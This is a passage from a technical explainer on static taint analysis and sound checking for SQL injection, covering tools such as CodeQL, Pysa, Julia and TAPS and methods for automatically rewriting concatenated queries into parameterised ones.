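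A source or sink missing from the analyser's models hides flaws, while a missing sanitiser causes false alarms on safe code. A missing propagation model can cause either, depending on what the analyser assumes about code it can't see. Pysa assumes that a function it can't see into returns tainted data if it receives any, which avoids some misses but adds false alarms. A tool that assumed the opposite would stop tracing the data at that call. In a CodeQL tutorial by Tweag (2025), the standard queries missed flaws that went through sarge, a Python library for running external commands, because they had no model for it.

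A row can also exist but fail to match a call. Pysa's model for SQLite names the `execute` method of one cursor class. If the analyser can't determine the type of `cur`, it can't connect the call to the row, which is why Pyre's documentation lists both good type information and complete models as conditions for accurate results. Generated code that receives `cur` as an unannotated parameter could easily cause this failure.

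Even a complete list of sources depends on a decision about which inputs to distrust. By default, CodeQL treats only data from the network as tainted for Java, but users can add local files, command-line arguments and database reads. If database reads are not added, an attacker could store a malicious name in one request and have the program concatenate it into a query in a later one. The analyser would not report this, because the name then comes from the database.

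A sanitiser that is too general also does harm. According to Pyre, declaring an HTML-escaping function safe for every purpose would hide SQL injections whose data passed through it. Both Pysa and CodeQL can limit a sanitiser to one type of flaw. CodeQL users used to write custom code for this, but since April 2026 they can declare it in a data file, as described in GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026). The new format also covers functions that check a value and return true or false, so the analysis stops tracking taint on the branch where the check succeeded. A column check declared this way would pass the analysis.

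People write many of these entries by hand, but programs can generate some. Pysa infers a summary for each function it can read and merges it with the handwritten models. CodeQL labels each entry with its origin so that a handwritten entry can override a generated one.

Language models have begun to write the lists as well. *QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extracted the functions that ten Java projects call and had a model classify each as a source, a sink or neither. The model's answer varied with the other functions in the prompt, so *QLPro* asked about each function in three different groups and took the majority answer. A model then paired sources with sinks and wrote a CodeQL query for each pair, 1,924 in all. Of the 62 confirmed vulnerabilities of various types in the projects, CodeQL found 24 (39%) with its official rules and 41 (66%) with the generated ones. The underlying analyser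 was the same, so many of the original misses were evidently due to the rules and not to the tracing.

A wrapper that uses such lists has a learned part, even if the tracing itself does not. A team could limit the consequences by generating the list once, reviewing it and keeping it fixed. The wrapper would then always give the same verdict for the same code, but any of the model's mistakes that the reviewers missed would remain in the list.

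### Why one bit is not enough

The rule taint(sanitise(*E*)) = U treats a sanitised value as clean wherever it is used. For SQL that can be wrong, since escaping protects an input only inside quotes, as the numeric `cardtype` column showed. If an analyser with one taint bit counts escaping as a sanitiser, it misses the flaw in the numeric position, but if it doesn't, it reports every correctly escaped string.

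Separate labels for each type of flaw don't help here, because a flaw in either position is SQL injection. Whether the value is safe depends on the text around it, and the program may assemble that text many lines away. The analyser must determine which strings the query can be and which parts of them come from the user.

Wassermann and Su, in *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities* (2007), compute this with a grammar. Their analyser for PHP turns each assignment into a grammar rule, so that the grammar generates every query the program might send, and possibly some others. For a query with an escaped name, the rules look roughly like this:

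```
sql  → "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" safe "'"
safe → escape(name)
name → any string          [from the user]
```

The label on `name` serves as the taint mark. Where two branches meet, the grammar lists alternatives instead of computing a join. The analyser then eliminates `escape` with a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads one string and writes another. This transducer copies every character and adds a backslash before each apostrophe. Applying it to "any string" gives all strings in which a backslash precedes every apostrophe, and the result keeps the user's label.

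Conditions also narrow the grammar. If a program tests a value against a regular expression, the analyser keeps only the matching strings on one branch and only the non-matching strings on the other. One flaw that Wassermann and Su found was in the news system Utopia News Pro, which checked that a user id matched `[0-9]+` but didn't anchor the pattern to the start and end of the string. Any input containing a digit passed, including one that closed the quote and deleted a table. A taint analyser that accepted the check as a sanitiser would miss this flaw, and one that ignored such checks would also flag a correctly anchored version. The grammar differs between the two versions, since after the faulty check it still generates any string containing a digit.

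The second phase examines each labelled part of the grammar. If the user's part can contain an odd number of unescaped apostrophes, the analyser reports it at once, because no such string can fit inside a single piece of the query. Otherwise the analyser replaces that part with a marker and checks whether every query the grammar generates has an odd number of unescaped apostrophes before the marker. If so, the input always sits inside a string literal and is safe if it contains no unescaped apostrophe, so the escaped customer name passes.

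An escaped input compared with `cardtype` is not inside quotes, so the analyser next checks whether the input can only be a number. It can't rule out other text, so it then checks for fragments such as `--` that can never form a complete piece of a query. Escaping leaves hyphens alone, so the input can still contain `--` and the analyser reports a flaw. If these checks don't settle whether an input is safe, the analyser tries to show that a single symbol of the SQL grammar can produce every string the user could supply, and reports a flaw if it fails.

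Wassermann and Su ran the analyser on five PHP applications. For input that comes directly from the user, it reported 19 real flaws and five false alarms, a precision of 79%. It also issued 17 reports about indirect input, such as data read back from a database. Wassermann and Su did not sort these into real flaws and false alarms because the answer depends on what the database can contain. The false alarms came from conversions between types. A handwritten sanitiser caused three of them by looking up each character's numeric code, which the analyser didn't model.

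The extra precision made the analysis slow. The largest application, with about 133,000 lines, took more than four hours on a computer of the time. Another took over three hours with only 8,000 lines, even after Wassermann and Su had removed two sections that convert forum markup, because each replacement in a series can multiply the size of the grammar. An application of 905 lines took half a second, which is a better guide to how long a single generated handler would take to check. The method also needs more detailed library models. A taint analyser only needs a row marking `str_replace` as passing taint, whereas a string analyser needs a model of what the function does to each character. Wassermann and Su wrote specifications for 243 PHP functions and still had to rewrite some unsupported code by hand.

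### Three kinds of tool

Much simpler checkers also find injection flaws. The simplest ones search the program's text for a pattern, such as a line that contains both `execute(` and a plus sign. They don't parse the code, so a line break or a comment can cause a wrong result.

Other tools parse the program and apply rules to its syntax tree. Bandit, a free checker for Python, works this way, as do most of Semgrep's rules. A typical rule looks for a string that resembles SQL and is joined to a variable. It recognises the concatenation however the programmer has laid out the code, but doesn't check where the variable's value came from. Semgrep can also replace a variable with a known constant, and its taint rules trace data within a function. Tracking data across functions and files requires the paid version. The free version would therefore miss the flaw in the program with `read`, `order_query`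 and `run`, unless someone declared `read` a source and `run` a sink.

CodeQL and Pysa follow data across the whole program. CodeQL builds a graph of the program elements that carry values, and its edges can connect a request in one file with a database call in another. Pysa makes the same connection by combining its function summaries. The table, which assumes complete models, compares this approach with the text pattern and the tree rule just described.

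| Program | Real flaw? | Text pattern | Tree rule | Whole-program data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a request field to a query inside the `execute` call | yes | reports | reports | reports |
| Joins them on one line, executes on the next | yes | misses | reports | reports |
| Collects the pieces in a list, then calls `"".join` | yes | misses | misses | reports |
| Joins a variable holding a constant table name inside the `execute` call | no | reports | reports | silent |
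| Joins a function parameter inside the `execute` call, with no caller in sight | depends on callers | reports | reports | silent |

The last row describes much of the code in tests of single functions. A wrapper that checks each function as the generator writes it has the same problem. The wrapper could treat every function parameter as a source, which would make it similar to the tree rule, or it could delay the check until the rest of the application exists.

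Data flow analysis also misses some mistakes that a tree rule can catch. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* warns against putting quotes around a placeholder, as in `'%s'`, even if the program passes the value separately. The database library may add its own quotes, which would leave the value outside the quotes. No tainted string reaches the first argument of `execute` in the program itself, so the equations above don't report the mistake. A tree rule for quoted placeholders would catch it, and a wrapper would need such a rule to check its own rewrites.

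Whole-program analysis takes longer and uses more memory. Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB per processor core for tracking across files, which is a lot for a check that may run after every edit an agent makes. A wrapper could use tree rules during editing and trace the whole program before accepting the code. The tree rule's false alarms can cause problems if the wrapper rewrites flagged queries automatically. Binding a constant customer name does no harm, but a placeholder can't stand for a table name, so the same rewrite would break the fourth program in the table.

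## Can a checker guarantee that it misses no injection flaw?

A checker can guarantee that it misses no injection flaw, but only for programs that meet certain conditions. A taint analyser is called sound if it reports every sink that untrusted data reaches unsanitised in at least one execution of the program. In the formula for remaining flaws, this means *r* = 1 for every program, not just on average.

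A sound checker can raise any number of false alarms. One that reported every call to `execute` would be sound for SQL injection but useless. For a static analysis, "sound" means that it catches every bug. Smaragdakis (2016) explains that for a dynamic analysis, which observes a running program, the word typically means that every warning is a true bug. The aviation standard DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, requires that a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A wrapper that accepts a program is asserting that the program has no injection flaw, so a sound wrapper may reject safe programs but must never accept a flawed one.

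### Why no analyser can be perfect

A perfect analyser would always finish, miss nothing and raise no false alarms. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, rules this out. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For injection, two lines are enough to show why:

```python
mystery()
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY " + request.args["sort"])
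```

Let `mystery` be any function that uses neither the request nor the database. If it returns, the second line runs and the program has an injection flaw. If it loops forever, the query never runs and there is no flaw. A perfect analyser could therefore determine, for every such function, whether it returns. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Every analyser must therefore give up one of the three properties. Giving up termination doesn't help a wrapper much, because when its time limit runs out it must either accept the program and risk a miss, or reject it and risk a false alarm. The theorem shows only that no single method gets every program right, so a particular handler may still be easy to check.

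Sound analysers give up precision. They compute a set of behaviours that includes everything the program can do and usually some things it can't, which is called over-approximation. In the example, the analyser assumes that `mystery` may return, so it reports the second line. If no behaviour in the set carries taint to a sink, no real execution does either, but the analyser may also report flaws that no real execution can trigger.

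To prove an analyser sound, its designers show that its rule for each type of statement covers every effect the statement can have. They then extend the guarantee to whole executions by induction on the number of steps. A single incomplete rule breaks the proof. In the aliased list example, a rule that taints `p` but not `parts` leaves out one of the effects of `append`.

### Julia, an analyser built to miss nothing

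The best-documented attempt at a sound injection checker is Julia, a commercial analyser for Java. In *The Julia Static Analyzer for Java*, Spoto describes it as the result of 13 years of work, most of it by one university researcher. Julia works on bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs, and turns each instruction into a Boolean formula that relates the taint of the variables before the instruction to their taint afterwards. In simplified form, with numbers for the successive states, two assignments look like this:

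```
part = sort              part1 ↔ sort0
sql  = base + part       sql2  ↔ (base1 ∨ part1)
both together            sql2  ↔ (base0 ∨ sort0)
```

The last line follows because the first assignment leaves `base` unchanged. It means that `sql` ends up tainted exactly when `base` or `sort` was tainted at the start. Julia combines the formulas of a whole method in the same way and applies the resulting summary at each call. If a call could go to several methods, Julia merges their formulas.

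Julia applies a separate rule to objects, treating one as tainted if tainted data can be reached from it. It therefore treats a list filled from a web request as tainted, but not a list of the same class filled with constants, even though both store their contents in a field of the same name.

In *Security Analysis of the OWASP Benchmark with Julia*, Burato, Ferrara and Spoto tested the Julia analyser on thousands of small Java programs, some with planted flaws and some that only look flawed. Julia missed no flaw in any of the benchmark's eleven categories. It found all 272 SQL injection flaws and raised 36 false alarms, a precision of 88%. Adding command injection, cross-site scripting and injection into two other query languages, LDAP and XPath, brings the totals to 686 flaws and 82 false alarms, a precision of 89%.

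One of the false alarms shows how over-approximation leads Julia to flag safe code. The program puts a user's value between two constants in a list, removes the first constant, and then reads the element at index 1, which is now the other constant. Julia doesn't distinguish the elements of a list, so it treats the element read as possibly the user's value.

In 2019 Julia's developers reported a wider comparison with more than ten free and commercial analysers, using the OWASP Benchmark and the Juliet suite, another public set of test programs. They concluded that Julia was much more precise than the others and had the only injection analysis that was sound and worked on industrial code. They stated exceptions to its soundness, including multithreading, where another thread can change shared data between two steps that the analyser treats as consecutive, and native code, which is machine code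 that a bytecode analyser can't analyse. Julia also found the command injection behind the 2017 data breach at Equifax.

A benchmark can't prove that Julia is sound in practice, although Burato and colleagues say that the absence of misses does so. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which is mainly about a detector for access-control flaws, also ran CodeQL on the benchmark's Java injection tests and reported a score of 0.49 and a false-positive rate of 0.51. The score appears to be the share of flaws found minus the share of harmless tests reported, because that calculation reproduces the scores of the paper's own detector to within rounding. If so, CodeQL also found practically every flaw, despite the gaps in its library models. The two tools differ mainly in precision on this benchmark, and its test programs are too small to show much about what either tool would miss in a real application.

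### What practical analysers leave out

Burato and colleagues acknowledge that Julia's injection analysis is sound only if it recognises all sources and sinks, which they call a daunting task given the number of Java frameworks. Spoto titles a section of his article "Java Does Not Exist" because commercial programs are rarely pure Java. Frameworks such as Spring create objects and call methods according to configuration files or annotations, so the calls don't appear in the program. An analyser that doesn't support the framework misses flaws and raises false alarms. In 2016 Julia only partly supported Spring, and Spoto admitted that frameworks were changing too fast for his team to keep up.

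Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues argued in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that this is normal. They knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that didn't make unsound choices on purpose. They called a tool "soundy" if it over-approximates most of the language but ignores some possible effects of a few difficult features. One such feature is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a string as code. A practical analyser may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance. The sound alternative is to assume that the string could contain any code, which would taint much of the program and overwhelm the user with false alarms. It would also slow the analysis, because the analyser would have to track far more possible values.

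The manifesto defends this practice by arguing that many users can tolerate misses, and it includes security analyses among its examples. That is reasonable for a tool that helps a person find flaws, since each flaw it finds is a gain. But when a wrapper accepts code because the analyser found nothing, each miss leads it to approve flawed code. Livshits and colleagues also asked developers to state clearly what their analyses exclude. Julia's developers do, so the dispute over whether Julia is "sound" or "soundy" is partly about words.

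Indirect calls cause similar trouble in Python, as in this dispatcher for the web shop:

```python
views = {"list": list_orders, "find": find_orders}
views[request.args["view"]](request.args["sort"])
```

Suppose that `find_orders` concatenates its argument into a query. To find the flaw, the analyser needs a call graph, a record of which functions can call which others. The second line names neither function, so the analyser has to work out what the dictionary may contain. If it can't, and continues without resolving the call, it doesn't track the taint into `find_orders` and reports nothing. A cautious analyser would treat the line as a possible call to every function in the program that accepts one argument.

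Reflection, in which a program looks up a class or method by name while it runs, causes the same problem in Java. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which a program stores the text `Target` in a variable and loads the class of that name on the next line. OPAL, a widely used framework for analysing Java, can identify the class only if its name is written directly in the call. When the name is in a variable, OPAL leaves the methods called through the resulting object out of the call graph and gives no warning. A missing call can also cause a false alarm if the overlooked method validates the input.

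### How many calls the tools miss

Researchers can measure missing calls by running a program and comparing the calls that occur with the call graph. The result is a lower bound on the misses, because no set of test runs covers everything a program can do. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites several such measurements. In 39 Python projects, the graphs built by PyCG, a well-known tool, contained only 49% of the observed calls. The median for 31 Java programs was 88%. For JavaScript, a tool that looks for calls to vulnerable code in npm packages missed 48% of the cases in a manually checked sample.

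Call graphs look much more complete on small test programs. According to *CPyGraph* (2026), both PyCG and the newer CPyGraph produced a graph with no missing calls for 103 of 112 tiny Python programs. Each of these tests a particular language feature, whereas a real program combines many, and one unresolved call can leave all the code reached through it out of the graph.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used the analysis tool Joern to find which functions two Python command-line programs could reach from their starting points. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, their query identified 11 of 134 functions as reachable, but 113 of the other 123 executed when they ran the program. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 supposedly unreachable functions executed. Four missing call edges accounted for 50 of the 113 asciinema errors. Three of those edges belonged to the command dispatcher, which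 stores a class in a variable and calls it later, much like the dictionary above.

The two programs are not typical, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied cases where Joern's call graph differed from one made by hand. The handmade graph was unreliable too, since both graphs marked 66 of asciinema's functions as unreachable and 57 of those ran. Five of the six security warnings in the two programs were in functions that Joern's graph wrongly marked as unreachable, and three of the five concerned operating-system commands. A wrapper that ignored code marked as unreachable would have discarded all five.

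Class hierarchy analysis is more inclusive because it assumes that a call may go to any method the class hierarchy allows, but it can still miss methods that run. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports that Android tools using it found only between 21% and 67% of the methods that ran. The analysis adds possible targets only for calls that the tool detects, so it can't compensate for calls that the tool misses.

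### Recall on real vulnerabilities

Injection analysers also depend on their lists of sources, sinks and library models, which can lower their recall further. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java Vulnerabilities*, ran CodeQL on known vulnerabilities in 110 Java projects and examined the ten queries that raised the most false alarms.

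These queries found 7 of the 81 vulnerabilities that they should have covered, including 2 of 24 cross-site scripting flaws and neither of the 2 SQL injections. CodeQL has many other queries, so these figures don't measure its overall recall. Sajadi's team also counted a flaw as found only if a reported path went through code that the developers later changed to fix that flaw.

These flaws had also survived whatever review and scanning the projects already used. If developers had removed the easy cases before release, recall on newly written code would be higher. But a guarantee must also rule out the flaws that survive. The SQL result rests on only two cases.

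Better rules let CodeQL find more flaws in the QLPro study, and another experiment had a similar result. In *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote a separate CodeQL query for each of 176 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, using the published description and the fix. For 53% of them, the query found the flaw in the old version and reported nothing in the repaired one. These queries reached an F1 score of 0.7, while CodeQL's standard queries reached 0.073. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect tool would score 1. However, the agent relied on published descriptions, which don't exist for flaws that are still unknown.

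CodeQL raises many false alarms even though it misses so many flaws. The ten queries produced 19,456 alerts that Sajadi and colleagues classed as false, or about 117 for each of the 167 project versions they analysed. Log injection accounted for 60% of them. The researchers read 500 of the false alarms and found that in 37% CodeQL had missed a check or some other constraint that made the code safe. In another 29%, the code was in a harmless setting, such as a test. Filters they wrote for the patterns they found removed 82% of the 500 false alarms, but also 7 of the 56 reported paths that led to real vulnerabilities.

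Precise tracing doesn't help with flows outside an analyser's scope. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) ran FlowDroid, a widely used taint analyser, on small test apps that leak private data. With its default settings, FlowDroid had a precision of 83% but a recall of 42%, and detected no leaks through native code or implicit flows. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, reached a recall of 95% when it explored the same apps, though it missed some flows in real apps that FlowDroid found. A model like this could help find flaws, but it offers no proof that it has covered every execution.

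### What the wrapper could honestly print

A wrapper can still offer a guarantee if it states the conditions. For the shop, an honest message might read:

```
orders.py: accepted for SQL injection
No text from a web request can enter the structure of a query, provided that:
  - list 14 names every source and sink the program uses
  - the library models and sanitisers in list 14 are correct
  - the database, local files and other services supply no hostile text
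  - no other thread or native code changes the data being traced
  - the program does not rebuild the text character by character through branches
  - the analyser applies its own rules correctly
Calls that could not be resolved: 0
Constructs outside the analyser's rules: 0
```

The wrapper can check the last two lines for each program. It can also reject any call to a library for which it has no model, so that a missing model causes a visible refusal instead of a silently missed flaw. It can't check whether an existing model is correct, so people have to review and test the models. The message also includes the flaw type, because a guarantee for SQL injection doesn't cover shell commands.

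The two zeros are meaningful only if the analyser detects what it has failed to analyse. Rafieian and colleagues tried to add this ability to three Java tools. They compared call graphs with real executions, used an AI agent to trace missing calls to the responsible places in the tool's code, and inserted warnings there. On programs not used in this process, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the unsoundness. That would be very useful to a developer, but a wrapper that relied on the warnings would still approve programs with gaps nobody had found. To support a guarantee, the wrapper needs to list the constructs its rules fully cover and reject any program that uses others.

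### The cost of rejecting the rest

A wrapper that rejected every program with hard-to-analyse features such as `eval` would be safe, but it could end up rejecting most existing code. Smaragdakis warns in lecture slides that handling complex features soundly leaves more than half of a program impossible to analyse. Livshits and colleagues observed that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid `eval`.

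Rejecting only suspicious cases leads to fewer rejections but is hard to do well. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote a rule that changes a verdict of "unreachable" to "unknown" if, for instance, a function has a private name or few known calls nearby. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema but none of the five that concerned security warnings, because the missing calls were several steps away, beyond the calls the rule checked. When they treated the programs as libraries, so that every public function was a starting point, the rule changed every "unreachable" verdict to "unknown", which made the verdicts useless.

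AI-written code changes this calculation because the generator can easily try again. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent reports on 47 places that the Java tools couldn't analyse. The agent rewrote 30 (64%) in an analysable form while preserving the programs' behaviour. If 15% of generated programs (an invented figure) contained such a construct and the generator could fix 64% of those, about 5% would still need a person. The share could be lower if the prompt told the generator from the start to avoid `eval`, reflection and libraries without models, or if the program used stricter interfaces that need only a local check.

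Repeated attempts are risky if the analyser has gaps, because the generator may happen to produce a version that passes but still contains the flaw. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) found that, because of gaps in the library models, ordinary-looking edits could remove about a quarter of confirmed CodeQL alerts without fixing the flaw. A wrapper that sends code back to the generator should therefore keep the original finding and accept the new version only if it can identify the change that removed the flaw, such as a placeholder replacing the concatenated value.

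## How can a program turn a concatenated query into a parameterised one?

A rewriter has to split the text the programmer wrote from the values that come from outside, and pass the two to the database separately. In the shop handler, the whole query is on one line, so binding `name` means deleting two apostrophes and moving a variable. Many programs build a query over several lines or functions, and add clauses only for some requests. The line that runs the query then contains only a variable such as `sql`, and the rewriter has to change the earlier lines that built the string.

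Suppose the shop also lets users narrow a search to one city:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
where = " WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
if "city" in request.args:
    city = request.args["city"]
    where = where + " AND city = '" + city + "'"
sql = "SELECT id FROM orders" + where
cur.execute(sql)
```

The query contains one or two values, depending on the request, so no single template fits the last line. A rewriter can make the program build the right template as it runs, or the rewriter can work out every possible query in advance. Researchers had tried both approaches by 2010.

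### Building the template while the program runs

Thomas, Williams and Xie chose to build the template at run time, in *On Automated Prepared Statement Generation to Remove SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* (2009). Their algorithm gives each string that helps to build a query a twin, which holds only the query's structure, and a list, which holds only the inputs. Their tool rewrites Java. In Python, the city search would come out roughly like this, with `_t` marking the twins and `_v` the lists of values:

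```python
name = request.args["name"]
where_t = " WHERE customer = ?"
where_v = [name]
if "city" in request.args:
    city = request.args["city"]
    where_t = where_t + " AND city = ?"
    where_v = [where_v, city]
sql_t = "SELECT id FROM orders" + where_t
sql_v = [where_v]
cur.execute(sql_t, flatten(sql_v))
```

Wherever the old program joined two strings, the new one joins their twins and nests their lists in the same order. If the user gives no city, `sql_v` is `[[name]]`. Otherwise it is `[[[name], city]]`. The nested lists form a tree whose shape reflects the branches the program took. Just before the query runs, `flatten` reads the leaves from left to right and returns `[name]` or `[name, city]`.

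The order matters because the database matches values to `?` placeholders by position. If a program puts a new clause in front of the existing ones, that clause's list of values has to go in front as well. Nesting preserves this order without any knowledge of the finished query. The rewriter also doesn't need to predict which branch the program will take, since the program updates the twin and the list as it runs. The same method should work in a loop, where each pass adds a placeholder and a value.

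Thomas and his co-authors tried the tool on four open-source Java projects. It correctly replaced 94% of all the SQL injection flaws they identified across the four projects, and the rewritten code stopped every attack in their tests. The percentage is approximate because the paper counts the flaws differently in different places. It corresponds to *f* in the formula for the remaining flaws, so it excludes flaws that nobody had identified.

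The rewriting also changed how some programs behaved, for example when a value was null, meaning absent. When Java joins a null to a string, it inserts the four letters `null`, so the old program searches for a customer with that name. The rewritten program binds a real SQL NULL and finds nothing, because `customer = NULL` is never true in SQL, even for rows where the customer is missing. In an `INSERT`, the old program stores the word `null`, while the new one stores a NULL. Most programmers would probably prefer the new behaviour, but other code may rely on the stored word.

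### Working out the query in advance

In a 2012 patent application, *Apparatus For Enhancing Web Application Security And Method Therefor*, Venkatakrishnan, Bisht and Sistla describe TAPS (Tool for Automatically Preparing SQL queries), a tool for PHP that they first presented in 2010. TAPS runs the program symbolically, carrying out the string operations with names standing in for the unknown inputs. It then parses the resulting query to identify which parts are values.

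The customer search shows the steps, here with one string operation per line and a constant sort column:

```python
1  name = request.args["name"]
2  q1 = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '"
3  q2 = q1 + name
4  q3 = "' ORDER BY placed_on"
5  sql = q2 + q3
6  cur.execute(sql)
```

TAPS builds a derivation tree that records where each piece of `sql` came from:

```
sql (line 5)
├─ q2 (line 3)
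│  ├─ q1 (line 2)     "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '"
│  └─ name (line 1)   user input
└─ q3 (line 4)        "' ORDER BY placed_on"
```

Reading the leaves from left to right gives the symbolic query:

```
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '⟨name⟩' ORDER BY placed_on
```

Venkatakrishnan and his colleagues extended an SQL parser to accept symbols such as `⟨name⟩`, so it recognises `'⟨name⟩'` as a string literal. If the symbolic query doesn't parse, TAPS leaves the program unchanged. Otherwise, it finds the data subtree, the smallest part of the parse tree that contains the whole value, and starts from there.

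In this program the literal straddles three strings. Its opening apostrophe is the last character of `q1` and its closing one is the first character of `q3`, so the smallest subtree that contains all of it is the entire query. TAPS deals with this by first trimming the neighbouring strings, so that the value stands on its own. It then walks up the tree from the value towards the root. At the first concatenation, on line 3, it replaces `name` with a placeholder and saves `name` in an argument list. At each later line it adds a statement that carries the list along:

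```python
name = request.args["name"]
q1 = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = "
q2 = q1 + "?"
q2_args = [name]
q3 = " ORDER BY placed_on"
sql = q2 + q3
sql_args = q2_args
cur.execute(sql, sql_args)
```

The rewritten code is wordier than a programmer's version would be, but the program still builds its own query, now with a question mark in place of the input. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues rely throughout on the fact that the program already contains the logic that builds the query, so the rewriter only has to find the variables that supply values.

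Trimming takes more care when part of the value is a constant. In `LIKE '%⟨name⟩%'`, the percent signs are wildcards that match any text, and they are part of the value. TAPS therefore has to move them out of the surrounding strings and bind `"%" + name + "%"`. Leaving them in the template would produce `%?%`, which isn't valid SQL.

### Branches, loops and the append-only assumption

This method depends on an assumption about partial queries, the strings that hold a query still under construction. The program may append other strings to a partial query, log it or compare it with null, but it may not split it, search it or read single characters from it. In the example, the rewrite removes the apostrophes from `q2` and changes its length, so code that cut `q2` at the last apostrophe or tested its length would get a different result. TAPS checks the assumption for each program and warns when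 code breaks it.

A program with branches has several paths to the same `execute` call. TAPS extracts the statements on each path and treats them as a separate program without branches. The city search has two paths, one with the extra clause and one without. Both need the same change to the line that adds `name`, so TAPS can combine them.

Paths can also conflict. Suppose one branch ends its string with `WHERE id = `, another ends with `ORDER BY `, and a line after both appends the user's input. The `WHERE` path needs a placeholder on that line, but the `ORDER BY` path can't use one because a column name belongs there. TAPS detects the conflict and leaves it to a developer. The number of paths can also grow quickly, since a search form with ten optional filters has up to 1,024 of them. The twin strings of Thomas and his co-authors avoid enumerating the paths.

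Loops have no fixed number of paths, so TAPS handles two special cases. If each pass through the loop builds and runs a complete query, and nothing in the query depends on an earlier pass, the tool treats the loop body as an ordinary program. If the loop only adds clauses, TAPS tries to summarise them as a repeating pattern:

```python
for city in cities:
    where = where + " OR city = '" + city + "'"
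```

The loop's summary is `(OR city = '⟨city⟩')*`, where the star means any number of repetitions. SQL allows an `OR` condition to repeat, so a placeholder inside the loop is safe, and each pass adds one value to the list. TAPS can summarise a loop this way only if every assignment in it either sets a string to a constant or an input, or appends something that doesn't itself grow from pass to pass. Loops that contain conditions or other loops generally don't qualify.

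### What TAPS could and couldn't transform

Venkatakrishnan and colleagues tested TAPS on PHP applications with known SQL injection flaws. They counted control flows, each of which is one path along which a program builds and executes a query. TAPS transformed 93%, 99% and 81% of the control flows in the three largest applications and all of them in the rest. None of the applications violated the append-only assumption, and no two paths conflicted.

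Loops were the main obstacle. TAPS couldn't summarise the loops that built queries in 18 control flows: 11 in Warp CMS, the largest application, six in AlmondSoft and one in Utopia News Pro. It did transform 23 other queries that involved loops. Two more failures in Utopia News Pro came from gaps in the SQL parser. Warp CMS also read whole queries from a file to restore its database, and in two places it ran a query typed into its user interface. TAPS can't usefully transform these queries, because the external text is the command itself.

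The 81% for AlmondSoft is less bad than it looks, because six failures at that rate imply only about 30 control flows. Three failures at 99% imply a few hundred in Utopia News Pro. Both percentages count the paths that the tool rewrote. The claim that the rewritten programs behave as before is based on how the algorithm works, so it is only as certain as the algorithm's assumptions.

TAPS changed only about 2% of the lines in Warp CMS and 5% in Utopia News Pro. Some of the changes would have been hard to make by hand. One query in Warp CMS had 27 arguments, and one in Utopia News Pro was built across six functions. For the flows it couldn't handle, TAPS listed the statements responsible, so a developer had to read only 195 of the roughly 22,000 lines in Warp CMS. The largest application took around two hours to process, and the three smallest took less than five seconds each. A single AI-generated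 handler is much closer in size to those three.

TAPS can also transform some paths and leave others unchanged, provided that no variable on an unchanged path depends on one the rewrite has changed. The unchanged paths remain open to injection. That may be a sensible compromise for a company with an old application that it can't switch off. A strict wrapper around a generator would reject a partly transformed program, since nothing is lost by asking for another version.

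### Adding a sanitiser instead

*Preventing SQL Injection through Automatic Query Sanitization with ASSIST* (Mui and Frankl, 2010) describes a tool for compiled Java programs that leaves the concatenation in place and makes the inputs safe before they enter the query. Much like TAPS, ASSIST first traces how strings flow into each query and computes the possible queries, with symbols for the inputs. In the paper's example, a bookshop lets users search by author or by price, and ASSIST finds three possible queries. One compares the column `author` with an input in quotes, one compares `price` with an unquoted input, and one ends after `WHERE` because the user chose neither search.

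ASSIST discards the incomplete query because it isn't valid SQL. For the other two queries, it looks up the columns in the database schema, which describes the tables and their types. The column `author` holds text and `price` holds numbers, so the author's name needs a string sanitiser and the price needs a numeric one. ASSIST inserts calls to these sanitisers immediately before the concatenations. The string sanitiser puts a backslash before dangerous characters such as apostrophes. The numeric sanitiser returns the input if it is a number. Otherwise it returns `null`, so the comparison matches no rows.

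This avoids the error with `cardtype`, where the programmer escaped a value that was outside quotes. It is also a smaller change than parameterisation, because the tool adds one call per input and doesn't have to remove apostrophes, pass argument lists through the program or change how the program runs the query.

The evaluation used five Java web applications and more than 32,000 test inputs, about 3,800 of which were harmless but resembled attacks. ASSIST stopped every attack that worked on the original applications and altered none of the harmless inputs. In the largest application, it slowed execution by at most 2%.

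Mui and Frankl also name cases their tests didn't include. ASSIST analyses only one pass through a loop, so it may miss queries built over several passes. If the same variable is used as text in one query and as a number in another, the tool can't select a sanitiser. It has to treat the value as a number, which disables the text search, or leave the problem to a developer.

The string sanitiser also depends on how the database treats backslashes. To avoid escaping an apostrophe twice, it leaves one alone if a backslash already precedes it. This is safe on a database that treats backslashes as escapes, but PostgreSQL by default treats a backslash in a string as an ordinary character, so an attacker who typed `\'` would still close the literal. Any backslash the sanitiser added would have no effect there either. Parameterised queries avoid this weakness because bound values never go through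 the database's rules for reading strings.

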